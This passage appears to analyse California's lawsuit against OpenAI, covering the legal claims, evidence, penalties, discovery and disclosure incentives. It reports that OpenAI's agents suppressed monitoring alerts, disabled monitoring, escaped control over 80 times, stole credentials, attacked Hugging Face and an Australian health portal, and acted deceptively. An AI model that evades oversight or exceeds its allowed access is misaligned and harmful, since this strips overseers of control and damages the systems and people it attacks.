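The complaint is 31 pages long, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, and makes two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

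Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice, so SB 53 could still support the case, but news accounts of the suit mention no such allegation. Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. Cal OES had already said that SB 53 did not require a report of the breach. SB 53's enforcement clause also provides only for civil penalties, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change its practices.

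The state's evidence comes largely from OpenAI's public statements. Bonta contrasts OpenAI's assurances that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight with its later admissions. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the suit covers incidents that OpenAI began disclosing voluntarily after the breach. For example, the Associated Press recounts that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

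This is how disclosure is supposed to lead to a lawsuit, but SB 53 seems to have had little to do with it, since OpenAI volunteered the admissions. In the introduction to its complaint, the state doesn't say whether the allegedly false assurances came from documents SB 53 requires or from ordinary publicity.

#### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta's investigation led OpenAI to tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

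The 80 incidents are cases OpenAI reported about itself, and nobody has confirmed that they were 80 separate cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Some may have been trivial. Bonta's press statement calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes them sound more alike than the evidence shows.

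Even so, the 80 cases show how much SB 53 misses. Its loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, so OpenAI probably had to report few or none of them to Cal OES. Legislators could have read the state's annual summary without learning of them.

#### What OpenAI allegedly knew

The state alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and that it knew its models could be destructive and deceptive when trying to finish a task. The state also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped.

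The case may depend on whether managers ignored a warning, and so took a risk knowingly, or missed it through carelessness. Carelessness fits less well with the allegation that OpenAI "knowingly" built dangerous models without safeguards. OpenAI says word of the agents' message board hadn't reached the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. The state apparently lacks the internal messages that could show who was told what. An obvious place to look is the discussion on June 27, when the people on call advised against stopping the test.

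The complaint is a little unfair to OpenAI on one point. The state writes that the company claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's published timeline, the company's own alarm went off on July 19, and its staff found the stolen credentials before they contacted Hugging Face.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of its SB 53 framework, breaking them would violate SB 53 too, and discovery would be the best way to find out.

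#### What the state wants

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair practices and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. The penalty would apply separately to the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group.

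If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a judge can also count misleading communications, as the trial judge did in a California case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh. An appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in that case in 2022. OpenAI has made many public statements about safety, so the method of counting could matter more than the $2,500 per violation.

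### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that it stonewalled. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes that, pointing to an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

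Pusateri also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He cited the company's technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

Other developers have had similar incidents, as he says, but that is a weak defense against a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. The published reports are better evidence for the company, because it can argue that a company trying to deceive the public would not have described so many of its own mistakes. The state can reply that the alleged deception came earlier, when OpenAI was assuring people that its tests were under control. No court has ruled on either argument.

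### How the case compares with Minnesota's

When Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in 1994, it also sued as a public plaintiff and relied partly on consumer-protection law. Private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, but Attorney General Bonta is exempt from that rule, so he doesn't need to find an injured individual.

California's great advantage is that it sued early. Bonta sued over an attack that injured nobody, less than four months after OpenAI admitted its role, whereas Minnesota sued the tobacco companies forty years after their Frank Statement.

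The lack of injuries also makes Bonta's case harder to prove. Minnesota could add up what it had spent treating sick smokers, while California has a breach that Hugging Face stopped within days and a list of other intrusions, many of which did little known damage. The nuisance claim is the more vulnerable of the two. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous, but that paint was still on the walls. Bonta has to persuade a judge that OpenAI's testing is still a danger and that its potential harm outweighs its social value. He can point to the incidents that came to light after July, while OpenAI will point to its new safeguards.

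Minnesota's lawyers also started with Merrell Williams's leaked papers, and Bonta seems to hope for something similar. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office has asked "anyone with information relevant to this case" to come forward. He also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. SB 53 may help him because it protects safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General. An employee who remembers a worrying message from May could tell him which file to request.

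Even with that help, discovery is slow. Minnesota received the last disputed documents three years and eight months after filing its suit. At the same pace, California would get OpenAI's documents in the summer of 2030, when the models involved in the breach will probably be long obsolete.

### How the documents could stay hidden

Daniel Ho, who teaches technology law at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow, who covers Silicon Valley lawsuits, added that this could happen only if the two sides don't settle before trial.

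OpenAI has a strong reason to settle before it hands over its internal messages. Bonta might accept if OpenAI agreed to the monitoring he wants. The public could well be safer as a result, but it wouldn't learn what OpenAI's managers knew in May. A settlement can still preserve evidence if the state insists. Minnesota's settlement kept two document depositories open, and NHTSA made Honda publish two outside audits. Bonta could ask OpenAI for both a depository and published audits.

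If the case continues, a judge will probably let the parties exchange sensitive documents under a protective order, which limits who may read them, as in the early tobacco cases. California's court rules presume that the public can see court records but make an exception for papers filed only in disputes over discovery. A document that OpenAI hands over may therefore stay secret unless one side uses it at trial or in an important motion. OpenAI also has a better argument for secrecy than the cigarette makers had, since a log showing how agents escaped could help somebody repeat the attack. That argument covers technical details but is much weaker for a manager's email about whether to stop a test.

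If OpenAI's lawyers directed its internal investigation after July 20, the company may be able to withhold much of that work as privileged. Messages that engineers sent each other in May and June are harder to withhold, because the engineers were probably discussing the tests rather than asking for legal advice.

The judge could also dismiss the case early. OpenAI can argue that even if all the alleged facts are true, they don't amount to a nuisance or a deceptive practice. If it won on both claims before producing its files, the public might see only the complaint and what OpenAI had already published.

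### The FTC and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A senior official confirmed the investigation on September 30 to Reuters, which called it the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. The investigation is broader than Bonta's suit, so it could show whether OpenAI's problems are typical.

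The FTC can order companies to answer written questions, hand over documents and testify under oath. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the order. The FTC has announced no findings, and Myrow warns that such investigations can take years. The public also might not see the evidence. In January 2024 the FTC ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three larger technology companies to provide information about their investments and partnerships. A year later it published a staff report but kept the companies' underlying files confidential.

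Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for records, but by September they had received little, according to Mission Local. A letter from a member has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but if the company resists, enforcing it usually takes a vote and then help from prosecutors or a court. The majority party generally controls subpoena power, so Democrats will be able to decide whether to use it when they take over both chambers in January.

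Congress takes longer than a judge to compel documents, but it can publish them much more freely. In 1998 a House committee subpoenaed the 39,000 tobacco documents from the Minnesota case and posted them online within weeks of the Supreme Court refusing to intervene.

A coalition of 15 states has also told OpenAI to preserve its Hugging Face records, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. This may be useful because SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep test logs or internal messages. A company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks serious penalties if somebody sues.

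| Who is asking | What they can compel | What they are known to have obtained |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General, by subpoena | Documents and answers | Public material, a few dozen redacted messages, and the figure of more than 80 losses of control |
| California's Attorney General, in the lawsuit | Internal files and sworn testimony, with a judge to settle disputes | Nothing yet |
| FTC | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | Nothing announced |
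| Congress | Nothing by letter; documents and testimony by committee subpoena | Little by September |
| Coalition of 15 states | Nothing by letter, though each state can investigate under its own laws | Nothing announced |

### Does this punish candor?

Lawsuits that start from disclosures may lead companies to disclose less. OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face breach than SB 53 required, and the state is now using some of the company's disclosures against it. Anthropic and Meta have admitted to intrusions by their models, but Bonta's suit names neither. The next developer that finds something alarming in its logs will presumably consult its lawyers about OpenAI's case before deciding what to disclose.

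Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the companies' own warnings about AI. One comes from a document that Anthropic had filed two days earlier as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so the groups are using a compulsory disclosure as evidence against the company that made it. This may discourage other companies from being as frank.

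The problem is worst for voluntary disclosures, because a company can stop making them. SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, so most of the important admissions are voluntary.

A legislature could reduce the conflict by widening that definition while limiting how officials use the reports. Officials could open an investigation based on a report but could not use it to prove a violation. For that, they would need documents they obtained by subpoena. A developer that left out a material fact would lose this protection. Honest developers would still face investigation and might still face a lawsuit.
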